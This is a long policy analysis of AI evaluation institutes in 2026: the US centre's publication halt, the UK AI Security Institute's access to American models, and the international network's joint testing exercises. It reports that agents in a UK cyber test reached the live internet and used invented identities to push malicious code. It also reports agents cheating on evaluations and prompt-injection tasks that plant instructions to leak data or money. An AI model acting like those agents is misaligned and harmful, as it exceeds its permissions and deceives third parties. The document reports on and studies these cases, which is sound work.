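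Readers can therefore infer little about any one American model when the centre publishes no results on any of them. If it published a single favourable report, they would start to wonder why the others had not appeared. If the centre resumes publishing on American models, it would do better to follow a fixed rule about which results to publish than to let officials decide case by case.

Foreign governments can also learn about American models from other sources. The UK institute has published named results for Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Digital Today reported in detail. The US centre's reports on Chinese models include scores for American models for comparison. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the UK institute and the US centre reported that the most capable models achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while K3 achieved it in none.

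Readers can learn much less about safeguards from these comparisons. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the K3 comparison, but criticised K3's safeguards for letting it attempt attacks. A Chinese official reading the two July reports would learn a good deal about the weaknesses of Chinese safeguards and hardly anything about how American ones fail. Whatever the reason for the halt, the official might reasonably conclude that the centre reports its rivals' faults and keeps American ones private.

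### Dangerous knowledge, rival agencies or foreign policy

The *Journal*'s sources linked the instruction to fears that people would use models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Secrecy makes sense for some findings. If a test shows that a model can break into widely used software, publishing the details before anyone has fixed the flaw would help attackers. The June order set up a clearinghouse to find such flaws and distribute fixes. Publishing private test questions would also let developers train on them.

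This explains why the centre might withhold details, but not why it would withhold overall grades, which the UK institute publishes. It also doesn't explain the deletion in May of an announcement of testing agreements, which contained nothing useful to an attacker. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House decided to keep the new testing framework secret too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Londoño (2026), of the Cato Institute, argued that an unpublished framework defeats its purpose.

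Rivalry between agencies explains more of what happened. The best evidence is Gold's report that the White House barred the centre from interagency meetings, since officials who handle classified material every day could safely hear the centre's results. Some officials complained to the *Journal* that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and allies of the AI industry. Even the apparent winners, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, clashed with each other, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

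Nearly all this evidence comes from unnamed sources, and people on the losing side of a policy dispute have reason to call it a turf war. Officials also had a real disagreement about which agency could do the job. Some wanted the NSA to take over testing, while others thought that only the centre had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way. The Brennan Center noted that CISA, one of the agencies the order put in charge, had lost a third of its staff.

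The table is the main evidence for a foreign-policy motive. Reports on Chinese models continued during the halt, and they fit the centre's mandate, which still includes assessing "adversary" systems and representing American interests abroad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that the centre kept this mandate when it was renamed in the autumn, after a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.

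But none of the accounts of the halt mentions an official giving a diplomatic reason. Confidentiality could also explain the pattern. American developers share unreleased models on condition that the government protects their secrets. By contrast, anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was already public when the centre tested it. A report on an American open-weight model would help show which explanation is right, because the centre can test one without the developer's permission. The centre used OpenAI's gpt-oss for comparison in 2025, but NIST's list includes no report devoted to an American open-weight model.

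On this evidence, rivalry probably explains the instruction, and confidentiality and security explain much of the longer silence about American models. Foreign policy may have helped get the Chinese reports published, but the evidence is circumstantial. The rivalry also hampers diplomacy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that in both the United States and China, the people who know most about testing often lack authority, while those with authority cannot test models themselves. That makes it harder to turn a political agreement to talk about AI safety into lasting cooperation.

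### Closer to the president

The November AP story added that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its two sources were former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Because the arrangement is informal, outsiders have no document showing who can stop a report. The reporting on the halt describes no case of anyone changing a result, though critics worry about altered findings. The known interference concerned what the centre could publish and whom it could talk to.

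The centre lacks prominence and money, so the hope that closeness will bring both is understandable. It gets $10 million a year from Congress and has a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Transformer therefore put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, and the UK institute has almost six times that amount. The centre has roughly 30 staff. A House bill would raise its funding to $20 million, and a more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million. The president's support could help such bills, but Congress would have to pass them.

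The argument about prominence is also partly right. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Mythos could do, but according to Transformer, the centre's own tests had little effect on the decision to block it. A direct line to the White House might have given those tests more weight. But so far the White House has mostly used its power over the centre to restrict it, by having the May announcement deleted and keeping the centre's staff out of meetings.

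An institute can be close to a head of government and still publish its findings. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute publishes results that name the leading American models. This may be easier for the UK institute because the companies it embarrasses are mostly foreign.

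## Britain's AI Security Institute and its access to American models

The UK institute can embarrass American AI companies without hurting British ones, but it needs the American companies' permission to test their unreleased models. In September 2026 it emerged that the institute also needed the White House's permission, as American officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them. The officials reportedly dropped the request 17 days after it became public.

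### From Downing Street to Mythos

Before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of three AI companies in Downing Street. According to a TIME feature republished by Magzter, they talked politely about the British economy until Sunak asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI's risks to those of pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to the summit. The institute gained access to models through this kind of persuasion rather than through legislation.

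By February 2024 the AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their release, according to its own list of posts. In April it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which several other countries' institutes now use. In May it announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies it depended on. The technology minister, Michelle Donelan, called this "British leadership in AI in action". NBC Boston's *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco* noted that critics were already faulting the government for its lack of AI regulation.

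The institute and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. By the end of 2025 the UK institute had tested more than 30 models. In its first trends report, which the UK government published in December 2025, the institute estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 it built an automated method for getting round the safeguards of the best-defended models, and reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations.

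The UK institute's biggest success in gaining access came in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Reuters reporter Sandle that Britain and the United States were the only countries with pre-deployment access to almost every leading Western model.

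### The change of name

In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and set up a team there to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. This suited a domestic audience that cares more about crime than about the theory of AI risk. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". That promise was probably meant at least partly for Washington, where many Republicans regarded work on AI bias as censorship. Four months later the US centre dropped "safety" from its name.

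The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had always been on security, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also asked it to study harms to society, such as the manipulation of public opinion, and that it had invited grant applications on them. The institute continued this work after its name changed, publishing research on whether chatbots misinform voters in September 2025 and a study of AI persuasion in *Science* that December. Its research seems to have changed little, so the new name probably did little harm to its testing.

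At the same time, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025) reported that ministers hoped to make similar deals with other developers. These deals may help the institute by keeping the companies friendly, but they also give ministers another reason not to offend companies whose models the institute tests.

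### Why voluntary access is fragile

The companies give the institute early access to their models and let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it can measure the full extent of what a model can do. If a company stopped cooperating, the institute could still test the public version after release, but the filters would hide many of the abilities it most wants to measure.

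As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the government would need new legislation to compel companies to share their models. Narayan said in August that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary system no longer protected the public. A British law could make access a condition of selling AI models in Britain, but it could not override an American order. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might keep its best models out of Britain.

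American officials had already begun deciding who could use the most capable models. In June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos and Fable, two White House offices also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind before a launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that OpenAI agreed. By August, organisations reportedly needed government approval for early access to either company's best models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the White House called the arrangement voluntary, but unnamed sources disputed this.

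The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in July that it was unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain would have access to the most important AI. Two months later, Britain learned that those terms could easily change.

### September and October 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 was for general use, while Mythos 5.1 was the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cyber security. Only vetted users could get Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was available only to "a set of US organisations" while the company worked with the American government to admit others. The UK institute did not get it. It could use Fable 5.1, but the stricter safeguards made that version much less useful for measuring dangerous abilities.

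On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber ability it rated "critical". The UK institute tested Astra that week, so it had not lost access to every new American model.

On 9 September, the British press picked up a *Financial Times* story about Mythos 5.1. Jones (2026) wrote in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Kelly (2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

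On 22 September, President Trump and Prime Minister Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who had reportedly told the US centre in June to stop publishing. The request was therefore part of a wider White House effort to control who tested American models and who saw the results. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models launched two days earlier.

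On 25 September, a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have Anthropic's model. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

On 28 September, the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, Astra attacked the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

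**9 October.** Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that the institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

On 12 October, Narayan was due to give a speech in London arguing that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to announce stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that these rules would apply to companies running critical infrastructure, so they would not oblige an AI developer to share a model.

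### What rests on unnamed officials

Most of what is known about the White House's part in the affair comes from people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute | Anthropic's announcement, and the institute's director |
| The cyber director's office made the request | Politico's unnamed sources, and an unnamed British official |
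| The US government wanted to test new models first | An unnamed senior American official |
| The White House reversed its decision after British lobbying | *The Telegraph* |

The senior official told Politico that the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is reasonable for a model that can find flaws in widely used software, and it fits the June presidential order, which let the government see such models before other trusted partners did.

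Butcher writes that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had already restricted it on 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico's story. Officials may have made the request long before journalists heard of it, or Anthropic may have been following the earlier rules on approved partners. The 17 days are the time between Politico's story and *The Telegraph*'s report of the reversal, when the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

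Even less is known about why Washington changed course. *The Telegraph* credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, which is plausible but flattering to the minister. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer American stance on AI safety, and the new rule on reporting incidents supports that view. But American officials may also have just finished testing the models they were worried about. If so, they could make the same request for the next model.

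### The dispute as a two-level game

Britain had more to lose than the United States if they failed to agree. Without early access, its institute would have to wait for the public versions of American models, while the US centre could keep testing the originals. The White House would eventually lose some useful findings from an institute far better funded than the US centre. By Putnam's reasoning, the side that can more easily do without an agreement should get better terms. It is therefore a little surprising that Britain apparently recovered its access so soon.

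One explanation is that the two governments reached an arrangement both could defend at home. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper. He had also presided over the signing of a self-regulation accord by AI companies. He could defend British testing to his supporters as long as American officials went first. Burnham had just promised at the UN to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common safety standards, which would have been awkward if his own institute had no new models to test. He could accept going second if the institute still got each model before its release. Nobody has confirmed that the governments agreed on these terms.

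The official's claim that a fixed policy applied to every model may also have understated the American win-set, since a rule sounds harder to change than a preference. The quick reversal suggests that the White House had more room to compromise than the official implied.

Private companies had promised Britain access and their own government asked them to stop, so this does not quite fit Putnam's concept of involuntary defection. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did not object. They had good reason not to, since the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw its best models, while Britain could threaten them only with a law that Parliament had not yet passed.

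Britain reportedly made its case in private, the better approach under Putnam's account of foreign pressure. A public campaign would have given Trump's supporters a foreign government to resist. Narayan gave his blunter speech about AI companies after the White House had reportedly conceded, although his staff had presumably planned it earlier.

### What the institute could say in public

The institute seems to have been more cautious about politics than about publishing its test results. It published its Astra post four days after Politico's story, when OpenAI's cooperation was in doubt, and the finding was unflattering to OpenAI. If the institute had wanted above all to please its suppliers, it could easily have waited. This is only one post, though, and outsiders cannot tell whether others were delayed.

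Judging by their titles, none of the posts the institute published during the dispute was about its loss of access. Public complaints could have annoyed the White House and embarrassed the companies, and ministers were better placed to make them. Former staff can speak more freely. Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientist, told *The Guardian* in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. The institute may agree with him, but it would risk much more by saying so.

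### Is it an honest broker?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute is "uniquely placed to play an honest broker role" because it has strong technical staff and belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. Britain also has no leading AI developer of its own to protect, apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. That removes a motive for bias that American and Chinese testers have.

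The institute's publications make it look less neutral. It had been publishing tests of named American models for about 20 months before it published its own assessment of Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. The Decoder called this the institute's first public estimate of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. The delay had a sound technical reason, since the most capable models had always been closed and the best closed ones were American. But the institute did not need permission to test Chinese open-weight models sooner.

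The institute's joint work with the US centre is harder to present as neutral. The two published joint tests of American models in 2024, but the only model they assessed together in 2026 was China's Kimi K3. This probably reflects the US centre's silence about American models, not a British decision to single out China. A Chinese official might still conclude that Britain helps the United States examine Chinese models but cannot get it to publish anything about American ones.

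Adam Beaumont, the institute's director before de Zoete, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the institute's advisory board includes national security experts. Their experience is very useful for testing cyber abilities, but officials in a rival state have reason to wonder who else sees the results.

The best evidence for the institute's honesty is its report of a failure in its own testing. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had gone onto the live internet and targeted real people. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took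 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The institute accepted much of the blame. It had left internet access open, had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and had set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agents to be unsolvable by the intended route. It also admitted that it had not reconsidered these risks quickly enough as models improved. It planned an outside review by METR, an American evaluation group, and published a further analysis in October.

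Disclosing the incident took less courage than it might seem, because a cover-up would have been risky and an admission was unusually easy. The institute had to tell GitHub, where the agents had tried to plant the code, and the maintainer had already seen part of the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just disclosed similar incidents. Still, the institute gave exact figures and named models from two companies whose goodwill it needed, when it could have published a much vaguer account.

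The admission does not seem to have hurt the institute much. OpenAI responded with plans to keep outside testing going safely, and the institute was testing Astra within weeks. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought better instructions might have prevented some of the deception, but said the institute was "doing great work", according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). American officials did not mention the incident when they gave their reasons for the September request, although they could easily have used it as an excuse.

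Because the institute could lose access to American models by criticizing them, other governments have good reason to believe its criticism, but less reason to assume that it will publish everything it finds. It could plausibly serve as a neutral intermediary between developers and allied governments, and perhaps between rivals on technical methods that each can check. It would be a poor judge of whether American or Chinese models are safer, because it needs American permission to examine the best American models but can download many of the best Chinese ones without China's permission.

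### Relying less on early access

In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the institute put less emphasis on testing models before release and help British companies become trusted testers of AI. It could, for example, set requirements for companies that check systems used in critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation body could then certify those that met them. The government has estimated that the whole British industry for checking AI could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

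They also want more research on ways to trace what AI agents have done and on verification, which could help governments check whether others are keeping an agreement about AI. The institute could do much of this without seeing any unreleased model. They warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly, for example by becoming a research funder. The institute has already gone some way towards becoming one. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 AI alignment projects from a £27 million programme.

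If the institute depended less on early access, the White House and developers could not threaten it so easily, and it could criticise American companies more freely. But much of its influence comes from that access. Its Mythos findings attracted attention because they appeared within a week, while governments and banks were still assessing how serious the risk was. Private British testers would need access to the same models, and American companies would have less reason to give it to them than to a government.

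The proposal would also give the institute a new conflict of interest, because it would set requirements for British testing companies while helping them win business. The US centre has a similar conflict, since it measures American technology while promoting it.

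## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

The UK institute and the US centre also belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), a group of ten that tests AI models together. Members have mostly run public benchmarks on open-weight models to find out why institutes get different results. None of the Network's published exercises has involved an unreleased model. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the Network's name, and in July 2026 they published their first joint guidance.

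### San Francisco, November 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but were not among the Network's eventual ten members. Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in September that Kenya would be the final member, joining Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

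The State and Commerce departments both supported the first meeting, in San Francisco that November. According to Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the Network had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising, sometimes with the State Department's help. Adan, Guest and Araujo expected scientists and technical staff to attend, rather than diplomats or national leaders.

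CSIS said openly, in a report Microsoft helped pay for, that the Network would benefit Washington by giving American officials a forum with the EU's AI Office. The Office was about to write codes of practice for the developers of the most advanced models, nearly all of them American.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and set four priorities: sharing research, testing models jointly, developing common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and involving countries at every level of development. The statement qualified each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", as the Seoul statement had. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that participants also allocated more than $11 million to research on AI-generated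 content.

### One model, three institutes

Just before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had run a trial joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results. The benchmarks were old and fairly easy, but this did not matter because the institutes wanted to study the testing procedure rather than the model.

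One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore's testers scored the model at 89.9%, Britain's at 94.8% and America's at 96.4%. The three teams then exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the corrections. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, slightly more than their stated margins of error combined.

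The second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, consists of questions about a passage of text. The passage does not answer some of them, so a model that invents answers loses marks. Britain's testers gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore's testers added four examples and got 77.5. The American testers, who spent longer refining their instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, got 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake this time. The British score was closer to what a casual user would get, while the American score was closer to what the model could do with help.

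That 9.4-point difference is larger than the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on most of the benchmarks in the US centre's evaluation. An institute can reduce the problem by testing every model in the same way. But if a minister compares one institute's score for a Chinese model with another institute's score for an American one, the difference may come from the instructions used in the tests rather than from the models.

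Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The testers had written their worked examples in English, which may account for some of the gap.

### More languages, then agents

The next two exercises were larger. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one that the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, and Singapore and Britain led another that July.

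| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed, one closed and the rest open |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Subjects | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Privacy, crime, copying, jailbreaks, cyber security | AI agents: fraud, data leaks, cyber security |
| American role | Joint leader | Helped with analysis | None |

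The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the February exercise. Members translated questions to produce 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them all, and an AI model graded the answers. Speakers of each language at the institutes then checked the grades. The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi. Britain also ran cyber tests on Mistral Large, including 13,000 prompts from a benchmark that France had developed for its own use. The members warned readers not to treat any result as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

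*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July exercise's tests of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Some of the 156 tasks in each language were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a web page or file contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. A third group was harmless but easy to do carelessly, such as posting a set of tweets when one contained a password.

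The larger of the two models behaved acceptably in 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23%. In the February exercise, which used conversations, some pass rates had reached about 99%. Two other AI models graded the agents and disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. When they disagreed, the AI graders were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

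Canada's testers made perhaps the most useful discovery. Both agents were safer in Farsi than in English when the user had asked for something harmless, even if an attacker had planted an instruction. The Canadians concluded that this was because the agents were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A team without Farsi speakers could easily have mistaken this weakness for a safeguard and reported it as one.

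In the British-led cyber tests, one task named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Faults in the test environment turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, hardly helped them.

The July report also contains small errors. Canada gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57%, while France gives it as 60%. In the cyber results, Model E gets worse as its answers are made more random and Model F does not, but the list of key findings reverses the two models. The members identified the models only by letter because they were studying methods rather than comparing products. This spares developers embarrassment but prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

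### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published record of what each member did in the joint tests. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's staff annotated answers in Kiswahili in the first 2025 exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks for the second, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The researchers found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Since Canada is a high-income country, national income does not fully explain the division of labour. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a bigger role.

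The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the Network, and Kenya had little control over the graders. This weakens the Network's legitimacy outside rich countries more than its credibility, since the published results disclose where the graders failed.

The United States did not take part in the July exercise, which came a month after the Commerce Department renamed its institute and gave it new orders. None of the published accounts explains its absence. The British-led team still used a version of a cyber benchmark that the US centre had written and published online.

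Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole Network, but smaller groups have continued joint testing. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes followed up the agent tests with 12 routine office tasks, such as helping a new employee get started.

### The Network without "safety"

Members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. They renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of trust and of unlocking AI's benefits. Nobody explained why the network removed "safety"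 from its name, but the British and American institutes had both dropped the word from their names earlier that year, and the US centre hosted the San Diego meeting.

In February 2026 the two governments published different accounts of that meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* covered only the science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* added that the US centre took part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would continue to advocate for American interests. It also credited the centre with founding the Network.

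Members agreed that testers should state their aims in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. These points of consensus show no trace of American influence, and a Chinese tester could accept all of them. American influence is easier to find in the later guidance, which builds mainly on a draft by the US centre. The guidance also recommends two testing tools, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, so several members got their own work into the text.

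### The July 2026 guidance

*Best Practice* (2026), published by the Network under its new initials, NAAIMES, is for companies and other outside organisations that test AI models. It covers tests in which software grades the answers, and some of its advice addresses problems from the joint exercises. It says testers should always grade models in the same way. They may vary the instructions to find the best a model can do, but should record every change. Following this advice would have shown readers why the three SQuAD scores differed, though it would not have made them equal.

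The guidance also asks testers not to refine their instructions on the questions they use for the final score. With 200 questions, they might use a handful to explore, 140 to 160 to refine the instructions, and the remaining 40 to 60 for the result. This prevents inflated scores, but the result is less precise because it rests on fewer questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives an example in which a score of 83% on 100 questions could mean anything from 74 to 89%. On 50 questions, the margin would be about 10 points either way.

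The members left out a great deal:

- tests of safeguards and of AI agents
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, compared with an internet search
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- how testers should build new evaluations
- how anyone should interpret the results

They had also not settled which checks a tester with little money should do first, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. At San Diego they had disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promised further work, particularly on agents. Meanwhile, individual institutes published their own answers to some of these questions. For instance,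 Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers testing whole applications.

Members agreed on testing guidance, but this did not guarantee that they would follow it. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, announced the guidance on 24 July. Under the guidance, testers should turn off internet access where a test does not need it, because models may look up the answers. Four days after the announcement, the UK institute discovered its own incident with agents on the open internet.

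### What members share

Members share most freely what they could also give to the public.

| Material | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Guidance, testing software, results on open-weight models | Anyone |
| Code, transcripts and unpublished questions from joint tests | Members taking part |
| Jailbreak methods | Developers and trusted governments, if testers follow Canada's advice |
| Unreleased models | Institutes with their own agreements with developers |
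| Classified findings | No known exchange through the Network |

In 2024, Adan and colleagues advised against seeking pre-deployment access for the whole Network. Companies might share less with any one institute if they knew that nine others would see the results, and some members have weaker computer security. The EU AI Office's power to penalise developers gives companies another reason for caution. Adan and colleagues also thought that methods for testing national-security risks might be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence.

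More sensitive cooperation has therefore gone through bilateral agreements. In 2024 these were mostly between institutes, but in 2025 the institutes were included in broader technology deals between governments. The United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in September and similar ones with Japan and South Korea in October. Each deal names the US centre and its counterpart as partners in developing better measurement and standards for AI, and also covers subjects such as quantum computing.

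These deals give governments more reason to pay attention to their institutes, but they also expose technical work to unrelated disputes. In December 2025, days after Britain became the Network's coordinator, newspapers reported that the United States had suspended its deal with Britain over trade issues that included food standards and a tax on digital services. The suspension does not seem to have stopped the two countries' institutes from working together. In 2026 they published a joint paper on analysing test transcripts, and that July they jointly assessed Kimi K3. Their collaboration began before the deal, which probably protected it. A partnership that began with one of these deals might not survive the deal's suspension so easily.

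### Should China join?

The American government called the ten founders "initial" members, but no others had joined by July 2026. The argument over adding members has mostly been about China, which is close to the frontier of AI development and has its own body for AI safety.

The case for admitting China to the Network is that dangerous AI systems could cause harm across borders, and that shared testing methods are less useful if one of the two leading AI powers does not use them. Adan and colleagues also argued that wider membership would make the Network more legitimate. However, existing members may not want to work closely with a rival, and some secret testing techniques, such as those that draw out a model's full abilities, may also help developers build better models.

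CSIS worried more about the Network growing too large than about rivalry. It favoured admitting other countries, but only those that could show enough expertise to contribute, because a small group can move faster and agree more easily.

Adan and colleagues proposed two compromises. China could become an associate member, with a place in working groups and access to some shared material, but no vote. Or the Network could admit particular Chinese scientists and research centres as observers on individual projects, and leave the government out. If a project went badly, the problems would be confined to that project. Partial inclusion had a precedent in the 2023 Bletchley summit, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings.

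The secrecy argument has weakened as the Network's agenda has narrowed. Chinese testers can already download the guidance, the software and the results. If admitted, they would mainly gain access to the conversations and to unpublished material such as France's cyber questions. Members would probably speak less freely with Chinese officials present, which is a real drawback because members learn by admitting mistakes to one another.

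Observer status for a single project looks like the best of these options. Members tested models in Mandarin in both 2025 exercises, but no Chinese institution took part. Chinese researchers could check translations and grades on a public model without seeing anything sensitive, much as Kenya's staff did for Kiswahili. Full membership is unrealistic while the United States describes its participation as a way to counter authoritarian influence. Beijing might still refuse observer status because it carries no vote.

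### Protection at a price

The narrower agenda has probably helped keep the United States in the Network. The Trump administration has kept its distance from the IPCC and from both international AI panels, but it hosted the Network in San Diego, and the centre was still a member when the guidance appeared. The United States, the Network's most important member, might well have left if the Network had kept "safety" in its name and still planned to interpret test results together.

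Interpreting test results was one of the Network's original purposes. In 2024 members planned shared approaches to "interpreting tests of advanced systems", but in 2026 they put interpretation out of scope. A minister who receives an alarming British result and a reassuring American one can now find out whether the testers used the same instructions, but not which result to act on. The new guidance mainly helps companies test AI models before adopting them, which is useful but does not require an international network of governments.

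A group with a narrow technical mandate can still contribute to a treaty, as the seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts did, though they also left political questions alone. However, their group included rival states and had a possible treaty to prepare for. The Network has no rival states among its members, is not preparing for any particular agreement, and has held no full exercise since July 2025. Its methods would be useful if governments negotiated an agreement, provided that members extend them to agents and safeguards, where members have already found the most serious problems.

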